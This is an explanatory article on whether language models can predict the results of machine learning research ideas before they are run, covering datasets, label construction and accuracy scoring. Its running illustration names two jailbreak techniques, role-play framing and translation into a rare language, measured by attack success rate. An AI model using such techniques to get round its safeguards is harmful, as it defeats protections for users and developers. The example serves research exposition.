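# Predicting which machine learning research ideas will outperform before implementation

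## What is being predicted, and why it is worth predicting

Machine learning builds programs that learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most research in the field is experimental. Someone proposes a new way to train or use a model, writes the code, runs it, and compares its score with those of existing methods. Many proposals do not help, and researchers usually find this out by running them. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write and answer questions) can read a description of the proposed methods and predict the result beforehand.

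### Ideas, benchmarks and winners

In this literature, a research idea is a written description of a proposed method, without results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with two ideas for jailbreaking a language model, which means wording or altering a request so that the model answers something its developers trained it to refuse. One idea might put the harmful request in a role-play, and the other might translate it into a rare language. The predictor reads both descriptions and predicts which attack will succeed more often.

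The answer depends on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with its own data and metric. For jailbreaking, the data might be a hundred harmful requests and the metric the attack success rate, the share of those requests that the target model answers. If the role-play gets 62 answers and the translation 48, the role-play wins on that benchmark. If the ideas being compared were defences, the one with the lower attack success rate would win.

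Papers usually report results on several benchmarks, and one method can win on some and lose on others. Wen and colleagues label the idea that wins on more benchmarks as the winner, and the two ideas plus that label make up an idea pair. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares ideas on one benchmark at a time, because a majority count can hide that an idea is good for one purpose and poor for another. Under either rule, the label records which idea won but not by how much. Often one of the two ideas is a baseline, an existing method that the new one is meant to improve on.

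### Why running the experiment is the expensive part

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out ideas they had not chosen. Forty-three people finished, each turning one idea into code, experiments and a short paper. They spent 103 hours on average, with an average of 112.6 hours on ideas written by people and 93.7 on ideas from a language model. At the study's rate of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, that is roughly $2,700 an idea before computing costs. Even these were cheap ideas to test, because the study was limited to new ways of prompting existing models so that people could finish within three months on a modest computing budget.

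Research agents, language model systems that propose, code, run and evaluate experiments on their own, take over much of the human labour, but the experiments still need machine time. A single run on MLE-bench, a set of past data science competitions used to test such agents, can take nine hours, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments that used 171,862 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The average was about 65 chip-hours per experiment, but changes to how a finished model runs took around 16, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on coding problems took around 400. The models they trained from scratch were tiny by commercial standards, with 100 to 190 million parameters.

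Costs like these rule out some kinds of research altogether. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to train a language model to propose better experiments by rewarding it for proposals that work. Training a model of 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes about 45 hours on a B200, a newer Nvidia chip. A standard training setup would have 100 updates, each with 32 research situations and 8 proposals per situation:

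100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals, and 25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 chip-hours.

They estimate that this would cost more than $16 million for the reward signal alone. A language model can instead read a proposal and estimate its gain in one query.

Most users face a milder form of the same problem, because an agent can write far more candidates than it can run and someone or something must choose among them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers a way to measure the value of choosing well. By its definition, a researcher who reaches the same score with half the experimental computing has twice the "taste", so doubling taste does as much as doubling the computing available for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their researchers ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so doubling taste halves the waiting on the same hardware but does not mean that half the hardware would be enough.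 Their measure also covers more than prediction, since it rewards designing good experiments and reading the results correctly.

If a predictor used to select ideas wrongly rejects one, nobody runs it and nobody learns of the mistake. Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that agents that run only their best-supported hypotheses in full never test their expectations about the rest at full scale. Kanke also cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which covered agents inside four frontier AI laboratories in February and March 2026 and found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

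### Three versions of the question

Studies that look alike in their titles often put different questions to the model, and an accuracy on one says little about the others.

Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues both study how to predict which of two described ideas will perform better. The predictor sees a research goal and a summary of each idea, and no code has to exist yet. This setup suits a doctoral student picking a next project, or a laboratory with five proposals and money for two. It also suits anyone who generates ideas by the hundred with a language model and needs to shorten the list before implementing any. But a summary leaves many details open. Two competent programmers can implement the same one differently and get different scores, so the predictor has to guess the typical result.

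One form of the problem is to predict which of two finished programs will score higher, which means judging how well each fits the data. Zheng and colleagues give the predictor the task, a written report on the dataset and both complete programs, and ask it to pick the winner and give a confidence between 0 and 1. The report might include the fact that only 8.5% of the examples belong to the class of interest, which favours some methods over others. A research agent faces this choice partway through its work, when it has drafted several programs in minutes and each would take hours to run. A person deciding what to work on next year faces a different question, because they have no programs to compare.

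**How much will one intervention change the score?** An intervention is one concrete change to an existing training recipe or program, such as a different learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large a step the model takes at each stage of training). Wang and colleagues define the task most carefully. They fix an environment *E*, meaning the reference model, its data, the budget and the test. The gain *g* of an intervention *a* is the change in score relative to the reference, with the sign arranged so that a positive gain is always an improvement. Training involves chance, and the same recipe run twice can end at slightly different scores, so the predictor aims at the middle of the range:

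predicted gain of *a* in *E* ≈ median of *g* over repeated runs of *a* in *E*.

The formula includes the environment because the same change can help one model and hurt another. In one small example from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), a simple text classifier had a log loss of 0.432 (an error measure, so lower is better). A language model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two, which reduced the loss to 0.361, a gain of 0.071. The predictor has to estimate that gain in advance.

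A team with a working recipe and a long list of possible changes needs to know how much each change is likely to help, as well as how the changes rank. A change that takes an extra week of engineering needs a larger expected gain than one that edits a single line, and a gain smaller than the normal variation between runs is hardly worth pursuing. Lin and colleagues also need a numerical prediction because their training method turns the predicted gain into a reward.

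Researchers disagree about whether to predict how much an idea will gain or only which idea will do better. Bansal and colleagues argue that a choice between two ideas shows which one the model prefers but not by how much. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, asked language models only to rank candidates, because in early trials the models were unreliable at forecasting absolute scores. Both positions seem right for their own purposes. An agent that can test only one candidate needs to know which is best, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that for such agents the exact value matters less than the comparison. Good estimates of gain would be more informative, since they would also identify the winners.

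### A measured result and a reviewer's opinion

Conference reviewers judge papers partly on novelty and interest, and many systems that generate research ideas similarly use a language model to score each idea for qualities like "excitement". Wen and colleagues object that peer review happens only after the experiments have been run, and that a reviewer's liking for an idea may have little to do with whether the method works. They suspect that people favor proposals with impressive mathematics.

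Si and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this. They took ideas that experts had rated on paper in an earlier study and had them carried out. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a human or a language model had proposed each idea. On paper, the language model's ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After execution, the language model's ideas fell to 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. Excitement scores also fell, from 5.7 to 3.9, for the language model's ideas and hardly changed for the human ones. For most criteria, an idea's rating on paper was only weakly related to its rating after execution.

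The data are strong evidence that the language model's ideas dropped further, but the later scores are still reviewers' scores, and with 43 projects the final difference between the two groups could be chance. The written comments help to explain the larger drop. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One of them called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". A rating of expected effectiveness is a kind of forecast, but no experiment can show that a 6 was wrong. Predictions can be scored if they name a result that an experiment could contradict, such as "the role-play will beat the translation".

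The winner on a benchmark need not be the better piece of research. Kanke points out that a small trial experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance. By that reasoning, a predictor that selected only near-certain winners would choose the experiments from which researchers would learn the least. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the highest score, but it matters a lot to someone trying to understand why a method works.

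### How a language model makes the prediction

The simplest approach is to ask an off-the-shelf model, used exactly as its developer released it, which of two ideas will perform better. Researchers can also fine-tune a released model, which means training it further on past pairs of ideas labeled with their winners. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds summaries of related papers, found by a search tool, to the prompt alongside the two ideas.

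The test is fair only if the model has not already seen the results. The ideas must therefore have results that came out after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. Wen and colleagues set that date at 1 June 2024 for their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and allowed the search tool only papers from before it. The descriptions of the ideas must not reveal the results either. In earlier neuroscience work, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed a model two versions of a published abstract, one with the findings altered, and asked which was the original. Wen and colleagues contrast this with their own task, in which neither description in a pair contains any findings.

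### The main studies, 2024 to 2026

Some of these studies ask neighbouring questions, about a fixed model on a new test, say, or about a training run already under way.

- February 2024: *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (2024). How well will a model perform with a given set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training?
- June 2025: Wen and colleagues. Which of two described ideas will win on most benchmarks?
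- June 2025: Si and colleagues. Do ratings of ideas on paper survive execution?
- September 2025: Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. What will a fixed model score on a new benchmark, given only a description of it?
- January 2026: Zheng and colleagues. Which of two finished programs will score higher?
- May 2026: Mule and colleagues. Which of two described ideas will win on one particular benchmark?
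- August 2026: Foster and colleagues. Which of its candidate programs should an agent run next?
- October 2026: Wang and colleagues. How much will an intervention gain, and do records from other environments help to predict it?
- October 2026: Lin and colleagues. Can predicted gains replace most real ones in training a model to propose experiments?
- October 2026: Bansal and colleagues. How far will an idea move the score, and in which direction?
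- October 2026: Kanke. Can agents forecast and rank the experiments that they propose themselves?
- October 2026: Jaffe and Sherburn. How much experimental computing does a model need to match a human expert?
- October 2026: *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026). Which candidate program would win if all of them ran?
- October 2026: *MLE-World* (2026). What will a program print, and what will it score?
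- November 2026: Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. Given the first fifth of a training run, how will the rest go?

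## Building a set of idea pairs with known winners

Researchers need many idea pairs with known winners, some for training a predictor and others for testing it. Running new experiments would be the cleanest way to get them, but carrying out both ideas in 1,585 pairs could cost more than $8 million at the roughly $2,700 per idea that Si and colleagues paid. Wen and colleagues instead collected other people's published results from tables in conference papers, and Mule and colleagues did the same with leaderboards, which are public rankings of methods by their scores on a benchmark.

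### Pairs from conference papers

A typical machine learning paper proposes one method and compares it with several baselines on several benchmarks. Wen and colleagues extracted the ideas and result tables from these papers, and took each baseline's description from the paper that first introduced it. This makes the descriptions fairer, because a new paper may describe its own method in six pages and a baseline in one sentence. A reader who had only that paper's descriptions could identify its own method from the amount of detail.

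They pair two ideas only if the same paper reports results for both on at least three benchmarks. In the jailbreaking example, suppose the role-play beats the translation by 62 to 48 on one set of requests and by 55 to 51 on another, but loses by 40 to 44 on a third. The role-play is labeled the winner because it wins two of the three benchmarks. The margins don't affect the label, so it would still be the winner if it had won twice by a single request and lost the third by thirty.

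The procedure produced 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs. One version of the abstract lists 1,444 test pairs, but the paper's page on the site of NeurIPS, the conference that accepted it, lists 1,585, and that is the number to use. Mule and colleagues, who obtained the test set privately from Wen and colleagues, count 1,750 pairs and do not explain the difference.

Sixteen annotators checked the test pairs in four rounds, and the error rate they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common error was misreading whether a higher or lower score is better. Lower is better for some metrics, such as perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), but the automatic extraction sometimes treated higher as better and so labeled the wrong idea as the winner. The next most common errors were wrong numbers, some of which did not appear in the paper, followed by metric names mistaken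 for benchmark names. The annotators rewrote the faulty pairs they could fix and removed the rest. They also removed unfair comparisons, such as those where a paper included one method only to show the best or worst score to expect.

The annotators could correct mistakes in copying from a paper. They had no way to correct a paper whose own numbers were misleading.

### Pairs from leaderboards

Mule and colleagues started from Papers with Code, a website that kept leaderboards for many benchmarks. Shortly before the site shut down, they copied 1,918 leaderboards in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with text. The entries linked to 5,713 papers.

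A leaderboard entry sometimes points to a later paper that used the method as a baseline and described it in a line or two, rather than to the paper that introduced it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore read each paper to check whether the method originated there and, if not, searched the references for the original. Two NLP experts reviewed the cases where the model had low confidence. This step added another 908 papers.

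A language model then wrote a research goal for each benchmark and a description of each of the 9,722 ideas. It was instructed to describe each idea as if it were new, and to leave out results, comparisons, claimed advantages, dates and names. Names matter because a model given the name "BERT", a well-known language model from Google, may recall BERT's results instead of predicting them.

The researchers compared the test-set descriptions with the original papers. About 4% were incomplete, including one that left out a special loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise). About 8% were incorrect. The researchers fixed small errors, such as a wrong output dimension, and deleted ideas whose descriptions gave a different method altogether. One of these descriptions added an adversarial component to a BERT-based system, when the real method was plain fine-tuning. The researchers report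 this check only for the test set, so the training descriptions presumably still contain errors at a similar rate.

The finished dataset has 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards, with 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. It excludes about 30% of the candidate pairs because their benchmarks had no usable research goal. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, listed by ICLR, is another version of the same work with the same pairs, so it does not count as a second dataset.

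The pairs are also spread very unevenly across benchmarks. A leaderboard with *n* entries has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten entries and 1,225 for fifty, so the twenty largest benchmarks supply about 45% of the dataset. MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, supplies 864 pairs. Two of the twenty involve images rather than language, one testing how well models sharpen blurred photographs and the other how well they locate people's limbs.

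### A small leaderboard worked through

Suppose five ideas appear on one leaderboard in the same year, and the metric is an error rate.

| Idea | Error rate | Normalised error | Unified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 19% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 23% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| E | 30% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Mule and colleagues first rescale the metric so that it runs from 0 to 1:

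normalised error = (error − lowest error) / (highest error − lowest error).

For B this is (19 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.45. They then check whether higher values go with better or worse places on the leaderboard. Here they go with worse places, so they subtract each value from 1, which gives B a unified score of 0.55. About 85% of their benchmarks have only one metric. For the rest, they average the rescaled values of the metrics that every entry reports.

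Averaging can rank two ideas in a different order from the leaderboard. When it does, the entry involved in the most disagreements is removed and the disagreements are recounted, until none remain. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the methods that are good on one metric and bad on another, which are among the hardest to judge.

The label is now easy to read off, since the idea with the higher unified score wins. The tier depends on how far apart the two scores are, measured in standard deviations (σ) of the scores on that benchmark:

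Δ = |score of one idea − score of the other| / σ.

In the example, σ is about 0.323. D and E are 0.35 apart, so Δ is about 1.1. This falls in the window from 0.8 to 1.2, which makes them a "hard" pair with D as the winner. A and D are 0.65 apart, so Δ is 2.0 and the pair is "medium" (1.8 to 2.2). A and E have a Δ of 3.1, which makes them an "easy" pair (2.8 to 3.2).

The other seven pairs are excluded. B and C are nearly tied, with a gap of only 0.15σ. A and B are also excluded, even though A makes roughly half as many errors as B, because their gap of 1.4σ falls between two windows. Each remaining pair goes into the dataset twice, once in each order, which also allows a test of whether the order changes a model's answer.

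"Easy" therefore means far apart relative to the other entries on the same leaderboard, even if the difference is too small to matter in practice. If the five error rates had run from 10.0% to 10.2% with the same relative spacing, every label and tier would be identical. On a benchmark where the best methods have all converged, the two methods in an easy pair might differ by less than two runs of the same method do.

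The windows also remove a large share of the close contests. If scores on a benchmark followed a bell curve, about 43% of all pairs would be less than 0.8σ apart, and the three windows together would keep only about 28%. Someone choosing between real projects can't discard the close contests beforehand, so a predictor's accuracy on this test set is probably higher than it would be in use. Mule and colleagues built a second test set without tiers, which keeps all 705 possible pairs from 46 leaderboards outside NLP and is more realistic in this respect.

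### Within one paper or across papers

When both ideas come from the same paper, one team ran them both, usually on the same data and with the same evaluation code. But authors favour their own method and may spend weeks tuning it while running the baseline with default settings, so the baseline can lose even if it would have won with equal tuning. The annotators who checked the conference pairs could remove openly unfair comparisons, but they couldn't tell from a results table whether a baseline had been poorly tuned.

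Taking the baseline's description from its original paper does not solve this and can add a mismatch. The predictor is given a description of the method as its inventors designed it, while the score may come from a quick rerun by a competing team.

Most methods on a leaderboard were run by people who wanted them to do well. Leaderboards also bring together methods that nobody has compared directly, which is closer to the position of a researcher with two project ideas. However, two entries can differ in model size, training data and computing budget as well as in the idea. PIQA and BoolQ, which test everyday physical reasoning and yes-or-no reading questions respectively, are among the benchmarks that supply the most pairs. Many of their entries are large general-purpose language models, so the winner may just be the larger one. According to the instructions for extracting ideas, an entry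 might also be an ensemble (several models whose answers are combined) or the score of human test-takers.

Within-paper pairs are better controlled than leaderboard pairs, but their errors tend to favour the new method. Errors in leaderboard pairs are probably larger, and their direction is harder to predict.

### Many benchmarks or one

Mule and colleagues give a good example of why the benchmark matters. The Efficient Audio Transformer, a sound classification method, has the best result on a balanced version of the AudioSet benchmark. On ESC-50, another sound benchmark, it scores 96%, while the best method scores 99.1%. Labeling the winner by a majority of benchmarks would hide that difference, and the label would also depend on which benchmarks happened to be included.

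Choosing the winner by majority across benchmarks reduces the noise from single runs, which are all that many papers report. Suppose one method averages 80.5 over many runs and another averages 80.0, and single runs of each have a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing one run of each would pick the wrong winner about 24% of the time. If three benchmarks all had this gap and independent noise, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time. The real improvement is likely smaller, because a badly tuned baseline tends to do badly on all three.

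Wrong labels limit how high any predictor can score. If a tenth of the labels in a test set were wrong, a perfect predictor would score 90%. Neither dataset includes an estimate of how many labels would change if someone reran the experiments. The second test set that Mule and colleagues built gives a partial hint. In 51 of its 705 pairs, about 7%, the order on the metric used for the label contradicts the leaderboard's ranking. The winner can therefore depend on which leaderboard column is used, even before accounting for randomness in training.

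The single-benchmark label seems more useful for most purposes, because a researcher might actually ask which of two ideas will do better on a particular benchmark. A label based on several runs would be better still, but leaderboards rarely include them.

### Splitting by date or by idea

Wen and colleagues split their pairs by date, but only one idea in a test pair has to be newer than the model's cut-off. The other can be an old baseline that appears many times in the model's training data. The model still cannot have memorised which idea won, because the comparison appeared only in the newer paper. However, the new idea is usually the unfamiliar one, and a separate check is needed to see whether models use this difference to predict the winner.

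The main dataset of Mule and colleagues has no such date. They group the ideas on each leaderboard by year, merge years with too few papers, and send 80% of each group to training and 20% to testing. An idea assigned to training or testing on one leaderboard keeps that assignment on all the others, so the predictor is never tested on an idea it trained on. Closely related ideas, such as two variants of one architecture from different papers, can still be split between training and testing. The predictor also trains on ideas from the same years as the test ideas, and sometimes from later ones, which gives it some hindsight that it would lack if someone used it to plan next year's work.

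The larger worry is that the test papers may have been in the model's pretraining data. Many of them are old enough, and Qwen3, the released model Mule and colleagues use in most of their experiments, has no publicly documented cut-off. They think memorization is an unlikely explanation for their results, because the descriptions contain no scores and the model would have to have memorized the order of two particular methods on a particular benchmark. They add that models without the extra training do poorly on the task.

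These arguments are evidence against memorization, but they do not rule it out. A model could pick the winner without having memorized the exact comparison if it had memorized that one of the methods was the best of its year. And a model that fails at first might learn during fine-tuning to use information it had already partly memorized.

Their second test set is better evidence because its entries come from papers dated 2024 or later. These papers all postdate the December 2023 cut-off of Llama 3.1, the other model they trained, but not all postdate GPT-5's, which they give as September 2024. Only 52 pairs consist wholly of papers from 2025, so an accuracy near 50% on those pairs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

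*Proof of Time*, a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, handles dates more strictly. The model gets a frozen collection of evidence from before a cut-off date, has no internet access, and must predict outcomes that became known only later, including citations, prizes and the best scores on benchmarks. This controls what the model can look up but not what it learned in training, so the model must still predate the outcomes.

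Splitting by date is the sounder choice for a test. Its main drawback is that newer models may have trained on the test papers, so new pairs have to be added regularly. Papers from after June 2024 were not in GPT-4.1's training data, but GPT-5's could include some from the first three months after that date, and later models' could include more. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark that scores research ideas partly by how conference reviewers treated them, adds new data every six months for this reason.

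### Published successes

Both datasets are also biased because papers mostly report ideas that worked. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ideas and publishes only the 20 that beat their baselines. The new idea then wins every published comparison, although it won only 20 of the 100 the laboratory ran. A predictor trained on such papers gets very few examples of sensible-looking ideas that failed, which are mainly what its users want it to spot.

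The bias is strongest in pairs that compare a paper's own proposal with a baseline. Pairs drawn from leaderboards are somewhat less biased, because most published methods rank below some other published method and so appear as losers in many pairs. But even these losers worked well enough to be published.

Including rejected papers is one way to widen the range. *IdeaReward* compares ideas within the same conference and research area and sorts them into four levels, from papers chosen for a talk or a spotlight down to rejected papers with low review scores. *InnoEval* (2026) takes an idea, searches for the most similar paper at each level of acceptance, and forms pairs from the results. Of its 372 pairs, 172 are easy, with a wide gap between the reviewers' decisions, and 200 are hard, with a narrower gap.

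A paper's rejection is weak evidence that its method failed in experiments, because reviewers also judge novelty and authors seldom submit a method that did not work at all.

The only real way to avoid a bias toward successful ideas is to choose the ideas first and record every result. Si and colleagues assigned ideas to researchers at random, so a failed idea counted as much as a successful one, but the experiments required so much human labour that the study stayed small. The set can be far larger when the experiments are short programs that a machine can run unattended. Zheng and colleagues have 18,438 comparisons between such programs.

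## Scoring the guesses

A model's score on a set of idea pairs depends heavily on how the researchers count its answers. The same answers can score 20% under one reasonable rule and 56% under another.

### Why researchers ask twice

When comparing two ideas, language models often favour the one in a particular position in the prompt, usually the first, regardless of what it describes. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues therefore give the model every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. If the model picks the role-play attack both times, its answer is consistent. If it picks whichever idea comes first, the role-play attack in one order and the translation in the other, its answer depends on position.

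Both studies count a pair as correct only when the model picks the right winner in both orders. Strict accuracy is the share of pairs that are correct by this rule. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same idea in both orders, whether or not that idea is the right one.

The precaution is necessary because the order of a pair can change a model's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries. When they had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Small models can be much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an inconsistency rate of 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, against 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Newer models still differ widely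 in how much order affects them. Of the four in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), two hardly reacted to order, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B switched winners on nearly half of the pairs where they made a definite choice.

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so some of their inconsistency is unrelated to order. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini changed about 14% of its verdicts when asked the identical question again. A swap test alone can't distinguish this randomness from the effect of order.

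### What a model scores without any insight

Consider three strategies that ignore what the ideas say.

A strategy that always names the first idea has a strict accuracy of 0%. The winner comes first in one order and second in the other, so the strategy is right once and wrong once on every pair.

A guesser who tosses a new coin for each order has a 1/2 chance of being right each time, so the chance of being right both times is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Their strict accuracy is 25% on average.

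Another strategy is to toss one coin per pair and keep the same answer when the order of the two ideas is swapped. Each pair is then right in both orders or wrong in both, so strict accuracy is 50% on average.

So strict accuracy has no single chance level. On a two-way question, a score of 40% is worse than guessing only if the guesses are consistent.

A more familiar measure counts every answer separately and takes the share that are right over both orders. This averaged accuracy follows from the strict one:

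averaged accuracy = strict accuracy + ½ × inconsistent share.

Counting each inconsistent pair as half right gives the same accuracy as scoring every answer separately. The model answers each pair twice, and when it is inconsistent it names each idea once, so exactly one answer is right. Suppose a model is right twice on 50 pairs out of 100, wrong twice on 20, and inconsistent on 30. It has given 100 + 30 = 130 right answers out of 200, or 65%. Counting the inconsistent pairs as half right also gives 50 + 15 = 65 out of 100.

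| Strategy | Consistency | Strict accuracy | Averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first idea | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| New coin for each order | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| One coin per pair | 100% | 50% | 50% |

All three strategies score 50% on averaged accuracy, which makes it the better measure of whether a model has any insight at all. It is also how often someone will be right if they ask once, with the ideas in random order. Strict accuracy is more useful for judging whether a model's answers are stable enough to rely on, which matters if nobody will repeat the question with the order swapped.

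### GPT-4.1 at 51.9%

Wen and colleagues report that off-the-shelf GPT-4.1, when given retrieved papers, scored 51.9%. They describe such models as "no better than random guessing", but under the strict rule that is true only if the model was almost perfectly consistent.

GPT-4.1's published score of 51.9% is compatible with an averaged accuracy anywhere from 51.9% to about 76%. If the model gave the same answer in both orders on every pair, its averaged accuracy was also 51.9%, and the description fits. If every error was an inconsistent answer, the inconsistent share was 48.1%, and half of that adds 24.05 points, for an averaged accuracy of about 76%.

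Suppose GPT-4.1 could identify the winner in some share of the pairs and guessed on the rest. To score 51.9%, it would need to identify the winner in only 4% of pairs if it guessed the same idea each time it saw a pair, 36% if it guessed at random each time, and 52% if it always guessed the first idea.

Wen and colleagues do not report consistency, so the nearest evidence comes from the other dataset, where Mule and colleagues count the consistent pairs for each model. Their off-the-shelf models were right on 58% to 69% of those pairs. If GPT-4.1 was similarly accurate on its consistent pairs, its consistency was between 75% and 90% and its averaged accuracy between 57% and 64%. This estimate relies on results from different pairs, and those of Wen and colleagues may be harder. Still, GPT-4.1 seems more likely to have had a weak ability to pick winners than none.

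Without the missing figure, it is also unclear how much fine-tuning helped. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 77.0% on the strict rule, so its averaged accuracy was between 77% and 88.5%. The reported scores allow for an improvement in averaged accuracy of anywhere from 1 to 37 points, though neither extreme is plausible.

### The small models at 20% to 30%

Mule and colleagues' untrained 8-billion-parameter models scored between 20% and 30%. In the main text, they describe this as around random guessing, which they take to be 25%, but in an appendix they call it "substantially below chance".

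Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, was right in both orders on 175 of the 869 test pairs, wrong in both on 78, and inconsistent on the other 616. It chose the same idea in both orders on only 29% of pairs. Random guessing would have done so on about half, so Qwen3 was mostly answering by position. But when it was consistent, it was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, while random guessing would have been right about half the time. The model therefore had some ability to pick the better idea, which isn't apparent from the strict score of 20%, since that counts only the pairs it got right in both orders.

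The formula gives the following for several of their models. "High" is the setting that lets GPT-5 reason longest.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Consistency | Averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 56.5% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5, high | 61.1% | 89.0% | 66.6% |
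| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.1% | 94.4% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3's strict accuracy by 57 points and its averaged accuracy by 24. More than half of the strict gain came from the model no longer changing its answer with the order of the ideas. The choice of rule can also change which model is ahead. GPT-5 leads the fine-tuned Llama by about 5 points on strict accuracy but trails it by about 5 on averaged accuracy.

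On the second test set, which has pairs from outside NLP, the untrained Qwen3 scored 3.6% and the untrained Llama 3.8%. Coin tosses would score 25%, so not knowing the answers doesn't by itself explain such low scores. In a ranking exercise on the same leaderboards, Qwen3 was consistent on only about 5% of comparisons, which puts its averaged accuracy near 51%. Here the untrained model does look like it is guessing, by naming the same position nearly every time.

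### Other ways of counting

Counting every inconsistent answer as an error is harsh. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language models as judges, traces the swap to a 2023 procedure that recorded an inconsistent pair as a tie. Giving half a point for each tie produces the averaged accuracy again, and *mimeo* (2026) scores its comparisons this way. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research proposals, reports order-sensitive pairs separately and leaves them out of the total. The total then measures only the quality of the stable answers, so a model can score well while giving very few of them.

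Zhao and colleagues ask the model for the probability that a run will win, instead of the name of the winner, and average the probabilities from the two orders. If a model gives one run a 90% chance of winning in the first order and 40% in the second, the average is 65%, so that run is the pick. The strict rule would discard the pair, even though the model was much more confident in the first order than in the second.

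Some evidence suggests that inconsistent answers contain information. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could tell an original machine learning experiment from a version with a methodological flaw. The models often chose correctly in only one of the two orders in which the pair was shown. In those cases, the more capable models' written reasons identified the actual flaw more than 86% of the time. It is unclear whether the same holds for predicting results, because a future score can't be found in the text the way a flaw can.

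Zheng and colleagues use a simpler score, plain accuracy. The winner comes first in half of their pairs, so always naming the first program gets 50%. Their best model gets 61.5%. GPT-5's 61.1% in the table above is a strict score, so the comparable figure is its 66.6%, though GPT-5 was tested on a different task from theirs.

### How much could be luck

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is

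*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited number of such pairs. For GPT-4.1, *p* is 0.519 and *n* is 1,585, so the standard error is 0.0126 and the interval runs from 49.4% to 54.4%.

| Pairs | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 45 | 35.4% to 64.6% |
| 300 | 44.3% to 55.7% |
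| 1,585 | 47.5% to 52.5% |

Halving the width of a score's confidence interval takes four times as many pairs of ideas. Wen and colleagues gave human experts 45 pairs, which is too few to distinguish a score of 60% from a consistent blind guess.

The formula is unreliable for small sets with scores near 0% or 100%. A model that got all 45 pairs right would have an interval of zero width, as if it could never get another pair wrong. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, would run from about 92% to 100%.

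The interval can also rule out an explanation. On 600 of the test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieval, with an interval of about 38% to 46%. A consistent blind guesser would very rarely score that low. Either many answers were inconsistent or the model tended to pick the losing idea. When Wen and colleagues gave the model only abstracts of related papers, it favored older ideas and scored 38.8%.

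*n* has to be the number of pairs, not the number of answers. Mule and colleagues' tables count 1,738 items for 869 pairs because each pair appears in both orders, and using 1,738 would make the interval about 30% too narrow. For their own significance tests, they use a bootstrap, drawing thousands of new test sets at random from the original one to measure how much the result varies. They avoid the error by always drawing the two orders of a pair together.

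The pairs are not independent, because an idea near the top of a leaderboard appears in many of them, and a model that misjudges that idea gets several pairs wrong. The true intervals are therefore wider than the formula gives, probably much wider for leaderboard data. Resampling whole leaderboards would estimate them better.

### Before comparing two accuracies

- **Same scoring rule.** Strict accuracy can be converted if the consistency is known. If it isn't, the averaged score lies somewhere between the strict score and halfway from there to 100%.
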